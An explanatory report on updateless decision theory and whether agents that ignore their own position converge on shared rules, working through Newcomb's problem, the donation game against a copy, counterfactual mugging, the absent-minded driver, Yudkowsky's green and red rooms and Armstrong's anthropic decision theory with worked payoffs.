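# Updateless decision theory and how it leads agents to shared rules

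## What background does the question need?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose. An agent here is anything that has beliefs and preferences and chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Wei Dai (2009) proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, to fix cases where the standard theories seem to lead to bad choices. In most theories, the agent uses everything it has learned to pick the best action in its current situation. A UDT agent instead picks the complete plan that looked best before it learned anything, then carries out the part that applies to its situation. Because this choice ignores the agent's own place in the world, several agents who reason alike might all pick the same plan without communicating. The question of whether they would takes some decision theory and a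 little game theory to state properly.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she doesn't, she has more fun, so passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

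Whether the student passes depends on whether she studies, so it would be a mistake to argue that she should skip the work because skipping is better both if she will pass (5 against 1) and if she won't (−2 against −8). Decision theorists agree about her case, but they dispute which kind of dependence makes an argument of this form fail. Much of the disagreement between the rival theories is about that question.

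An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it makes any observation, and updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Dai's post gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. The prior probability that the second ball is red is 1/2. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent discards every possible order of balls that begins with white and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The prior probability that the first two balls are both red is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, and dividing this by the 1/2 probability that the first is red gives an updated probability of 4/9 that the second is red.

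An action is what an agent does on one occasion, while a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In ordinary life, one can usually judge an action without asking what the agent would have done had things looked different. LessWrong's page on UDT describes a case where one cannot. An experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent how it landed and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The agent has two possible actions but four possible policies, since each of the two observations can go with either action. Always taking $20 pays $20, always taking $10 pays $10, and the two policies that treat heads and tails differently pay nothing. So taking $20 on seeing heads is worth either $20 or nothing, depending on what the agent would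 do on seeing tails.

### The giving game

You and another player each decide, once and without communicating, whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 3. A player who declines keeps the 1. Each cell of the table lists your payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You keep** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Researchers who study cooperation call this a donation game. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) uses the same cost and benefit for one of the two games in its simulations. The donation game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of its four payoffs: the highest is for exploiting a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being the lone cooperator. Here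 those payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

One option strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other player does. Keeping strictly dominates giving because it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other player gives, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player keeps. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both give, either could move from 2 to 3 by keeping. If only one gives, that player could move from −1 to 0 by keeping. If both keep, either would drop from 0 to −1 by giving, so this is the only equilibrium. It leaves each player with 0, although both would prefer the outcome where each has 2.

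The dilemma depends on two assumptions. First, the payoffs represent everything the players care about. A player who valued the other's gains as much as her own would count giving as a net gain of 2 and would have no dilemma. Second, the players meet only once. When the game repeats, players can reward generosity and punish its absence, and a large literature shows that cooperation can then survive among selfish players. With only one round, any reason to give has to come from something other than future rewards or punishments.

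### Newcomb's problem and the game against a copy

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected the agent to one-box, and is empty otherwise.

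Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that many discussions leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent then has plenty of time to think and may reach a new conclusion. It knows how accurate the predictor is. It cares only about the money from this one episode, so it has no reason to build a reputation.

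Suppose the other player in the giving game is an exact copy of you, with the same beliefs, preferences and way of reasoning, sitting in a separate room with the same information. Neither of you can influence the other, but you will both reach the same conclusion, so the only results that will occur are 2 each and 0 each. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with larger stakes, in which two psychological twins receive $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect.

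David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against such a twin is a Newcomb problem, and the giving game makes this easy to check. Adding 1 to every payoff in the table doesn't change how the options compare. Keeping is then the same as taking an extra transparent box with 1 in it. The opaque box, which you get in either case, holds 3 if your copy gives and nothing if your copy keeps. Your copy's choice corresponds to the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

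### What the two standard theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what the agent should expect given that it performs the act. Writing *A* for the act and *S* for the possible states of the world, the agent maximizes

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × U(*A* and *S*),

where P(*S* | *A*) is the probability of the state conditional on the act. Put loosely, the agent does what it would be happiest to learn that it had done.

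Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. In Lewis's formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents alongside several others, the agent considers the hypotheses *K* about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and maximizes

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*K* and *A*).

The probability P(*K*) is not conditional on the agent's act, so the agent may not raise its confidence in a good state merely because one of its options would be a sign of it. The theories agree in the student's case, since studying is evidence of passing precisely because it helps to cause passing.

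EDT and CDT give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz calculates the expected values under EDT for an agent who is 95% confident that the predictor is right. One-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and with these amounts it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT, the agent assigns some probability *p* to the million already being there, and *p* is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing for every value of *p*.

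EDT and CDT also disagree in the game against the copy. Under EDT, giving is worth 2, because the copy will have given too, and keeping is worth 0. Under CDT, if *q* is the probability that the copy gives, giving is worth 3*q* − 1 and keeping is worth 3*q*, so the agent keeps. The evidential case for giving doesn't depend on an exact copy. If the other player matches your choice with probability *r*, giving is worth 3*r* − 1 and keeping is worth 3(1 − *r*), so EDT favours giving when *r* is above two thirds. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches you 90% of the time. At that rate, giving is worth 1.7 in the giving game and keeping is worth 0.3.

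| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Take one box | Take both boxes |
| **Giving game against a copy** | Give | Keep |

Causal decision theorists have a good argument for taking both boxes. Schwarz asks you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to be as rich as possible. Whether the box is full or empty, your friend will advise taking both. You know this advice before you hear it, so you might as well follow it. One-boxers usually answer that they leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that passengers in business class are also richer than passengers in economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the better ticket. On this view, one-boxers were offered a better pair of options and chose the worse of the two.

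That reply is harder to apply to the game against a copy. No one in the giving game is trying to reward a certain type of agent, and both players face the same payoffs. Two CDT agents end up with nothing, while two EDT agents get 2 each. The argument for keeping relies heavily on the case in which you keep while your copy gives, and that case never occurs. Many decision theorists nonetheless hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational, since neither player's choice affects the other's. Neal, who counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, defends two-boxing in every scenario that someone could build with present technology. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, that the agent could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and that CDT itself would recommend taking one box, because a simulated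 agent's choice does cause the box to be filled.

### Plans that an agent later wants to abandon

Both theories also suffer from dynamic inconsistency, the problem UDT addresses most directly. An agent is dynamically inconsistent when its earlier self and its later self disagree about what the later self should do. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who resolves on Tuesday that if they buy whisky the next day, they won't drink it until the weekend, however tempted they are. On Wednesday they buy the whisky and drink it. Someone who doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday is not dynamically inconsistent, because their preference on Tuesday was only about that day.

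Weakness of will explains the whisky case, but an agent whose preferences are stable can have the same problem. Suppose a CDT agent considers Newcomb's problem the day before the predictor examines it. Its plans can still influence the prediction, so a binding commitment to take one box would probably cause the million to be there, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent would eagerly make one if it could. The next day the boxes' contents are fixed, and the agent prefers to take both even though its goals haven't changed. Likewise, before it is copied, a CDT agent would gladly bind itself to give, since the commitment would carry over to the copy and earn the agent 2 instead of 0, but once the copy exists, the agent wants to keep.

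An EDT agent holds to its plan in those two cases, but new information can make it abandon the plan. Schwarz sets an exercise in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000. An EDT agent pays to stop itself from updating on what is in the box. It knows that once it has seen inside, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because that will get it 1,000 more. It also knows that a good predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. At 95% accuracy, refusing to pay is worth 51,000, and paying is worth 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000.

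An agent that never revised its choice of policy would not need such measures. It could choose the best policy according to its prior, then use its observations only to look up what that policy prescribes. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes the idea this way.

Such an agent also disregards its own position, meaning facts like which copy it is, which role it has, or which way a coin fell. In a symmetric game like the giving game, position may be the only difference between the players. Two agents with the same prior and the same way of reasoning would then face the same problem, so it is natural to expect them to reach the same answer, much as Douglas Hofstadter expected of players he called superrational. This report examines the more general claim that agents who choose their policies without regard to their position will arrive at shared rules. A shared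 rule is a policy that several agents each adopt because their own reasoning leads them to it, without any agreement between them or anyone to enforce it.

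## How does updateless decision theory choose?

The first version of UDT, now called UDT1.0, treats the agent as a computer program and a decision as a choice of what that program should output. Dai set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

### The procedure

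The program, S, takes as input a string of bits, X, that holds all of the agent's memories and sensory data. Its output, Y, is the agent's decision. S can also read its own source code.

To compare outputs, S computes what would follow if it returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Every program that runs S on X would get Y back, so two copies of the agent with the same memories would both do Y. The choice also has consequences through programs that don't run S but whose results are logically linked to its output. Dai's examples are a program that always gives the same output as S, one that does so only for some inputs, and one that returns just the first bit of S's output. A predictor that works out what S would do is also such a program.

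Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it has a list of the ones it cares about, called world programs: P1, P2 and so on. An execution history is the complete record of what happens when a world program runs. The agent's preferences are represented by a utility function U, which gives a number to each list E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ of histories, one for each world program.

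The procedure then has four steps:

1. S receives the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, S estimates how the world programs would run if it returned Y on X. It usually can't be certain, so the estimate is a probability for each list of histories.
3. S multiplies the utility of each list by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility of Y.
4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

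McAllister writes M(X, Y, E) for the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if S returned Y on X. The expected utility of Y is then

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the lists E.

The world program for the giving game against an exact copy runs S twice on the same input, once for each player, so both calls return the same answer. S gets 2 if both calls return "give" and 0 if both return "keep", so it chooses "give".

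Dai points out that if what the agent wants to happen in one world doesn't depend on what happens in any other, its preferences split into a probability for each world program and a utility for each single history, so that U(E) = *p*1 × *u*(E1) + *p*2 × *u*(E2) + …. The weights *p*1, *p*2 and so on are the prior. They are part of the utility function, and the input X never changes them. X affects the choice only by determining which runs of S the output will control. The theory is updateless in the sense that P2 keeps its full weight even if the agent can tell from X that it is not in P2.

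UDT1.0 looks for the best output for each input separately. In February 2010 Dai changed the theory to compare whole policies instead, because the best output for one input can depend on the output for another. Both versions give the same results in the examples below.

### The "mathematical intuition"

Most of the difficulty lies in M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". How a given program runs is a mathematical fact, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could often work it out. A real agent can't, so it needs probabilities for mathematical claims, such as the claim that a predictor's program will match the agent's output. Dai left open how to assign these probabilities, and called even the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a "temporary placeholder". McAllister adds that the formalism doesn't specify how much of the world programs' source code M can inspect.

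It is also unclear what M should estimate. S is a fixed program, so it has only one output on a given input, yet M has to supply probabilities for what would happen if S returned something else. Dai (2006) responded to a version of this worry in an earlier mailing-list discussion, *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, by arguing that an agent cannot deduce its own decision before making it. If there were a general method for doing so, one could build an AI that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite. This explains why the agent has to deliberate, but not what the probabilities should be.

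So UDT1.0 specifies what an agent should maximize, but nobody could run it as an algorithm. Thought experiments avoid this problem by stipulating M's answers. UDT1.0 also assumes that someone has translated the agent's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which Dai listed as a second major open problem. In 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track.

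### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test case dates from March 2009, five months before the theory itself. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) imagines an honest and reliable predictor called Omega, which tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid when asked. Omega now tells you that you lost the toss, and asks for the $100.

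Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. You learn of the game only after the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to give a third party $1,000 if you refused. You will never meet Omega again. In a postscript, Nesov also supposes that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches of a quantum multiverse, so you can't justify paying by saying that another version of you is getting the money.

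Dai turned the story into a world program. Heads is the bad result in Dai's version, while tails was in Nesov's. The program starts the agent's balance at 100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads" and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Each side has a prior probability of 1/2, and utility equals the final balance. If Omega always predicts correctly, the results are as follows.

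| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average by the prior | Average after updating on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give $100** | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 | 0 |
| **Refuse** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A UDT agent compares 5,050 with 100 and pays. The difference, 4,950, is Nesov's figure for the expected gain from paying.

An agent that updates differs from an updateless agent only in the weights it gives the two worlds after the coin lands. It can accept all four balances in the table, that Omega is reliable, and that being disposed to pay would have earned it $10,000 after tails. But when it learns that the coin landed heads, it changes the weights from 1/2 each to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It then compares a balance of $0 if it pays with $100 if it refuses, and refuses.

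Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy before taking account of observations. The second is to recognize logical dependence by treating a choice as the output of an algorithm that may also determine what happens elsewhere. An agent that accepted only the second idea could give to its copy in the giving game and still refuse to pay Omega.

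Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Dai says only that paying must make the favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S would pay, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment if S would refuse. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000*a* on average and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*b*, so the agent should pay whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point.

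Whether a UDT agent pays Omega depends on which worlds its prior includes. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. Being an agent who pays is then worth $4,950(1 − *p*), and being one who refuses is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. An updating agent would disregard No-mega after meeting Omega, but a UDT agent still considers No-mega because its answer to Omega determines what happens in No-mega's world. Nesov's problem avoids this complication by taking Omega's existence as given, but UDT doesn't specify what the prior should be.

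### Prediction without updating

Dai's second example, which uses the urn with five red and five white balls, shows why a UDT agent can learn from experience even though it never updates. The world program draws the balls in some order. Before each draw, it runs S on the list of colours so far and treats the output as S's probability that the next ball is red. It then adds to S's score the base-2 logarithm of the probability that S gave to the colour that came up. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. S's goal is to get the highest average score over all the possible orders.

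Consider what S should return after one red ball, and call this output *q*. It affects the score only in orders that begin with red. By the prior, the first two balls are red and red with probability 2/9, and red and white with probability 5/18. The contribution of *q* to the average score is therefore

2/9 × log *q* + 5/18 × log(1 − *q*).

This is highest when the ratio of *q* to 1 − *q* equals the ratio of 2/9 to 5/18, which is 4 to 5, so *q* is 4/9. Updating gives the same number, though S reaches it without discarding any of the possible orders. The orders that begin with white keep their weight, but S's output on this input can't affect their scores.

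The same reasoning applies at every draw, so S's best output is always the share of red balls among those left in the urn. In a sample run that Dai printed, the first three balls were red, red and white, and S gave red probabilities of 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375 before those draws. The fifth red ball came out on the seventh draw, after which S gave red a probability of 0.

### When updating makes no difference

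The urn and the mugging differ in one respect, which a little algebra brings out. Take any input X and divide the world programs into those in which the agent receives X and those in which it doesn't. Writing *u*(Y) for the utility of a world's history if S returns Y on X, the expected utility of Y is

Σ *p* × *u*(Y) over worlds with X, plus Σ *p* × *u*(Y) over worlds without X.

If the second sum is the same for every Y, it can't affect which output is best, and the agent can ignore it. Dividing the first sum by the total probability of the worlds with X gives the ordinary updated expected utility, and it doesn't change the ranking of outputs because that probability is constant. So updating is harmless when the agent's response to an observation has no effect in worlds where the agent doesn't make that observation. This is true in the urn example. But in counterfactual mugging, the second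 sum is 5,050 if the agent would pay and 50 if it would refuse, so the agent can't ignore it.

This assumes that the agent's response doesn't affect whether it receives X in the first place. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is stranded in a desert, and a driver who can read its intentions will take it to town only if it is going to pay on arrival. The LessWrong user AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, sets the value of rescue at 10, the cost of paying at 1 and the value of being left behind at 0. Once in town, an updating agent compares 9 for paying with 10 for not paying, and decides not to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. An updateless agent judges by the prior, where paying is worth 9 and not paying is worth 0, so it pays. The hitchhiker who pays is better off in the actual world, unlike the person who pays Omega after heads.

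AlephNeil gives a more practical test. Ordinary updating, working backwards from the last move, is adequate in any finite game that contains only the player's own moves and chance events, as long as the player never forgets anything. It can fail if the player is forgetful, like a driver who can't tell the second intersection from the first. It can also fail if the game contains what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", mechanisms that respond to the player's strategy before the player carries it out. Omega and the driver in the hitchhiker problem are both examples.

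Few everyday decisions have either feature. A UDT agent that hears a forecast of rain takes an umbrella, because "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain" was already the best policy before it heard the forecast.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that when the methods disagree, selecting policies must do better, because an agent that selects policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, but the reverse isn't always true. The argument is correct if "better" means a higher expected utility by the prior. It won't persuade someone who thinks an agent who knows the coin landed heads should judge by what it now knows, since by that measure the agent is $100 richer if it refuses.

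### Where the idea came from

Dai started towards UDT with puzzles about copies, several years before the problem of Omega and its coin. Dai (2002) described a person with two copies, A and B, who must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If A chooses 1, the person wins a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If B chooses 1, the person wins a stereo, and otherwise the good television. The person likes the stereo least of the three prizes, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy that treats "I am A" and "I am B" as equally likely, and averages the values of the single prizes, picks option 2. The person then ends up with two televisions, so both copies should have picked option 1, which would have won the good television and the stereo.

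Dai first suggested that you should consider yourself to be both A and B, which gives the right answer here. He withdrew the suggestion in the 2002 message because of what it implies when the copies have different interests. In Dai's "amnesiac" prisoner's dilemma, the players don't remember which of the two prisoners they are. They get one year each if both cooperate and five years each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the cooperator gets ten years. Considering yourself to be both players would lead you to cooperate. Dai counted this against the idea, because a player who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting. But if both players run the same program on the same input, players following the 2009 procedure also cooperate. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums up the theory as "You're all your copies at once."

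The 2006 message came closer to the theory's final form. It described an ideal decision maker that finds every mathematical structure containing it, decides which of them it cares about, deduces how each option would affect each of those structures, and takes the option whose consequences it prefers overall. The agent never asks which structure it is really in. These structures became the world programs in the finished theory.

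Two months before the main post, Dai (June 2009) explained in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* why uncertainty about one's own position can't always be handled like uncertainty about the world. In the example, someone copies you while you sleep, and both of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. The first button gives you vaccine A, the second gives you vaccine B, and the third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you should press the third. But the value of "I get vaccine A" depends on what the other person gets, so you can't work out a utility for each position separately and then average them. Standard expected utility theory relies on being able to do this, because it assumes that your preferences in one possible world don't depend on what happens in the others.

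Nesov suggested in reply that the agent should choose a whole strategy, making a single global decision that includes each individual action. UDT1.0 solves the vaccine problem similarly. Both people have the same memories and see the same room, so the world program runs S twice on the same input. S returns the output that makes the whole history go best, without using a probability that it is the original.

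Philosophers had already proposed parts of updateless decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing whole policies to David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied it to a decision problem with infinitely many steps in 2004. They also mention a procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. A commenter under Nesov's post pointed out that Joshua Von Korff had already devised a version of counterfactual mugging, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.

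## Why choose one policy for every position at once?

UDT1.0 chooses one output at a time, which is enough in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has only one choice to make. In other problems, the agent chooses several times without remembering the earlier occasions, or has copies choosing in other rooms. The outcome then depends on all of these choices together, and the choices that look best from each position can be bad overall, even when nobody is predicting anything.

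### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a driver in a bar planning her way home. She has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If she misses both, she will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed the other. She knows all this before she sets out.

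The driver can't plan to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, because she won't know which is which. Always exiting gives her 0 and always continuing gives her 1. She can do better by leaving the matter to chance. If she continues with probability *p* at each intersection, she gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². The plan is worth

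4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. Her best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected value of 4/3.

Suppose she adopts this plan and comes to an intersection. Every trip passes the first intersection and two thirds of trips reach the second, so she gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. She then reviews her plan. If she continues with probability *p* from now on, she expects

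0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*).

The second bracket is the value of *p* at the second intersection, where exiting gives 4 and continuing gives 1. The total is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Her original plan gives only 1.6, so she now wants to exit twice as often as she had planned.

Yet she has learned nothing since she left the bar. She was already certain she would reach an intersection, and her preferences haven't changed. The new plan would also give her a poor result, since a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection averages 1, the same as one who never exits. The only plan she would keep after reviewing it this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the best plan.

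Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one intersection decides only what to do there. She will reason the same way at the other intersection, but she can't control her action there from where she is, so she should take that action as given and ask whether to depart from the plan only here. If she exits, she expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues from the first intersection and follows the plan at the second, she expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so she has no reason to abandon the plan.

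When the driver reviewed her plan, she treated the past and the future differently. She assumed that a change of mind at the first intersection would carry over to the second, but she kept the probability of 0.6, which is correct only if she followed the old plan at the first.

Letting the probability of being at the first intersection vary with *p* doesn't fix the calculation. A comment under Dai's 2009 post on the problem, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replaces 0.6 with 1/(1 + *p*). The expected payoff becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about *p* = 0.53. The commenter explains that this counts some trips twice. Every trip that earns anything reaches both intersections, so the numerator is twice 4*p* − 3*p*². If the driver counts each trip once, she gets the original formula and the original plan.

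Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, call the assumptions behind the reply plausible but see no reason to rule out others. They ask why a driver who will face identical circumstances later should think that changing her action now tells her nothing about what she will do then. They had called commitment to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior" in their original paper, but they couldn't settle how reasoning at the intersection should support it.

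UDT arrives at the initial plan without that reasoning. In Dai's world program, S receives a random string at each intersection and finds that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings. Dai also points out two weaknesses in the test that Aumann and colleagues propose. In some problems, a choice can pass the test without being the best plan. And if the driver can't randomize, no choice passes, because exiting looks better if she would continue at the other intersection, and continuing looks better if she would exit there. There is still a best plan in that case, which is never to exit.

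UDT's answer also has a drawback. Another comment under Dai's post notes that UDT doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection, which makes it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

The driver faces no Omega, and *Absent Minded Driver Dilemma* says that any problem she encounters is of her own making. The case also doesn't require ordinary forgetting. An organization may have to give the same simple instructions to many agents who act at different times, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein trace to a 1957 paper by Isbell. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) proves that, in equilibrium, a negotiator who can't tell one stage from another behaves like one who chose a single rule for accepting offers beforehand and applied it throughout. A committee might be in this position if its mandate sets the same rule for accepting proposals at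 every stage.

### Green and red rooms

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar problem for a group. You don't know the 256th binary digit of pi. If it is 1, an experimenter makes 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, the numbers are reversed. The copies all care about one another. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each person in a green room and take $3 from each person in a red room, and does so only if they all agree.

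You wake in a green room. If the digit is 1, 18 of the 20 copies see green, and if it is 0, only 2 do, so you raise your probability that the digit is 1 from 50% to 90%. The deal brings the group 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 if the digit is 1, and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 if it is 0.

| | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 | Average by the prior | Average after seeing green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | $12 | −$52 | −$20 | $5.60 |
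| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Everyone in a green room calculates a gain of $5.60 and accepts. Before the experiment, you would have wanted all of them to refuse, because the deal loses $20 on average.

Somebody was certain to wake in a green room and hear the offer, so that fact is no evidence about the digit. Each person becomes 90% confident that the digit is 1 because she finds that she herself is in a green room. Eighteen people find this out if the digit is 1 and two do if it is 0, but the experimenter makes only one deal with the group in either case. Weighting the outcomes by the number of people who decide therefore gives the gain nine times the weight of the loss, although the gain isn't more likely.

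The 90% figure would give the right answer if each person were betting for herself. Suppose each person in a green room places a separate bet, so that more people in green rooms means more bets. Each bet wins $1 if the digit is 1 and loses $3 if it is 0. At 90%, the bet is worth $0.60 to each of them. The bets are also worth making when the group calculates from the prior, because it has an equal chance of winning $18 or losing $6, for an average gain of $6.

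The problem arises even if the copies don't care about one another. Yudkowsky also imagined agents that care only about the number of paperclips in the world. Those in green rooms can accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. Under the prior, the bet loses one paperclip on average, but an agent that has updated on seeing green expects it to gain 0.6.

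The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that each agent should count only its share of the responsibility, which is 1/18 if the digit is 1 and 1/2 if it is 0. The paperclip bet is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the agent refuses. Dividing by the number of deciders cancels the effect of having updated, so the agent ranks its options as it would have using the prior.

Yudkowsky concluded that agents in general won't want their future versions to update on evidence of this kind, but he was uneasy about giving up such updates. An agent that infers nothing from its own existence may have no way to reject the hypothesis that it is a Boltzmann brain, a mind that random fluctuations have briefly assembled, complete with false memories. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that we shouldn't reject a way of forming beliefs because of how well it works with EDT. That seems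 correct as far as it goes. The green rooms show that something is wrong with combining the 90% credence with the value of the whole deal, but an agent could fix this by changing how it decides, without giving up the 90% credence.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets the probabilities aside and asks what an agent should do. ("Anthropic" reasoning is reasoning from one's own existence or position.) His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, takes a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" hold that she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, since she already knew that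 she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, since only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

Armstrong supposes that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The highest price she should pay depends on what she cares about. If she wants to raise as much money as possible for a cause, she loses the price *x* once after heads and gains 1 − *x* twice after tails. Her policy of buying is worth

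1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she regards her two awakenings as different people and cares about their average welfare, the gain after tails counts once. The policy is then worth 1/2 − *x*, and she should buy only below £1/2.

Selfish agents are harder to analyze because they need a criterion for who counts as themselves. Armstrong considers a variant with no Sunday Beauty, in which the experimenter creates one person after heads and two after tails. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and each is equally likely to be the one created after heads. If Beauty identifies herself by physical continuity, she doesn't care about a world where only Snow White exists. If she identifies herself by psychology, she cares about whoever exists after heads, since that person is just like her.

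| What the agent cares about | Value of buying at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| **A cause, or the total welfare of the copies** | 1 − 3*x*/2 | £2/3 |
| **The average welfare of the copies** | 1/2 − *x* | £1/2 |
| **Herself, by physical continuity** | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | £2/3 |
| **Herself, by psychological continuity** | 1/2 − *x* | £1/2 |

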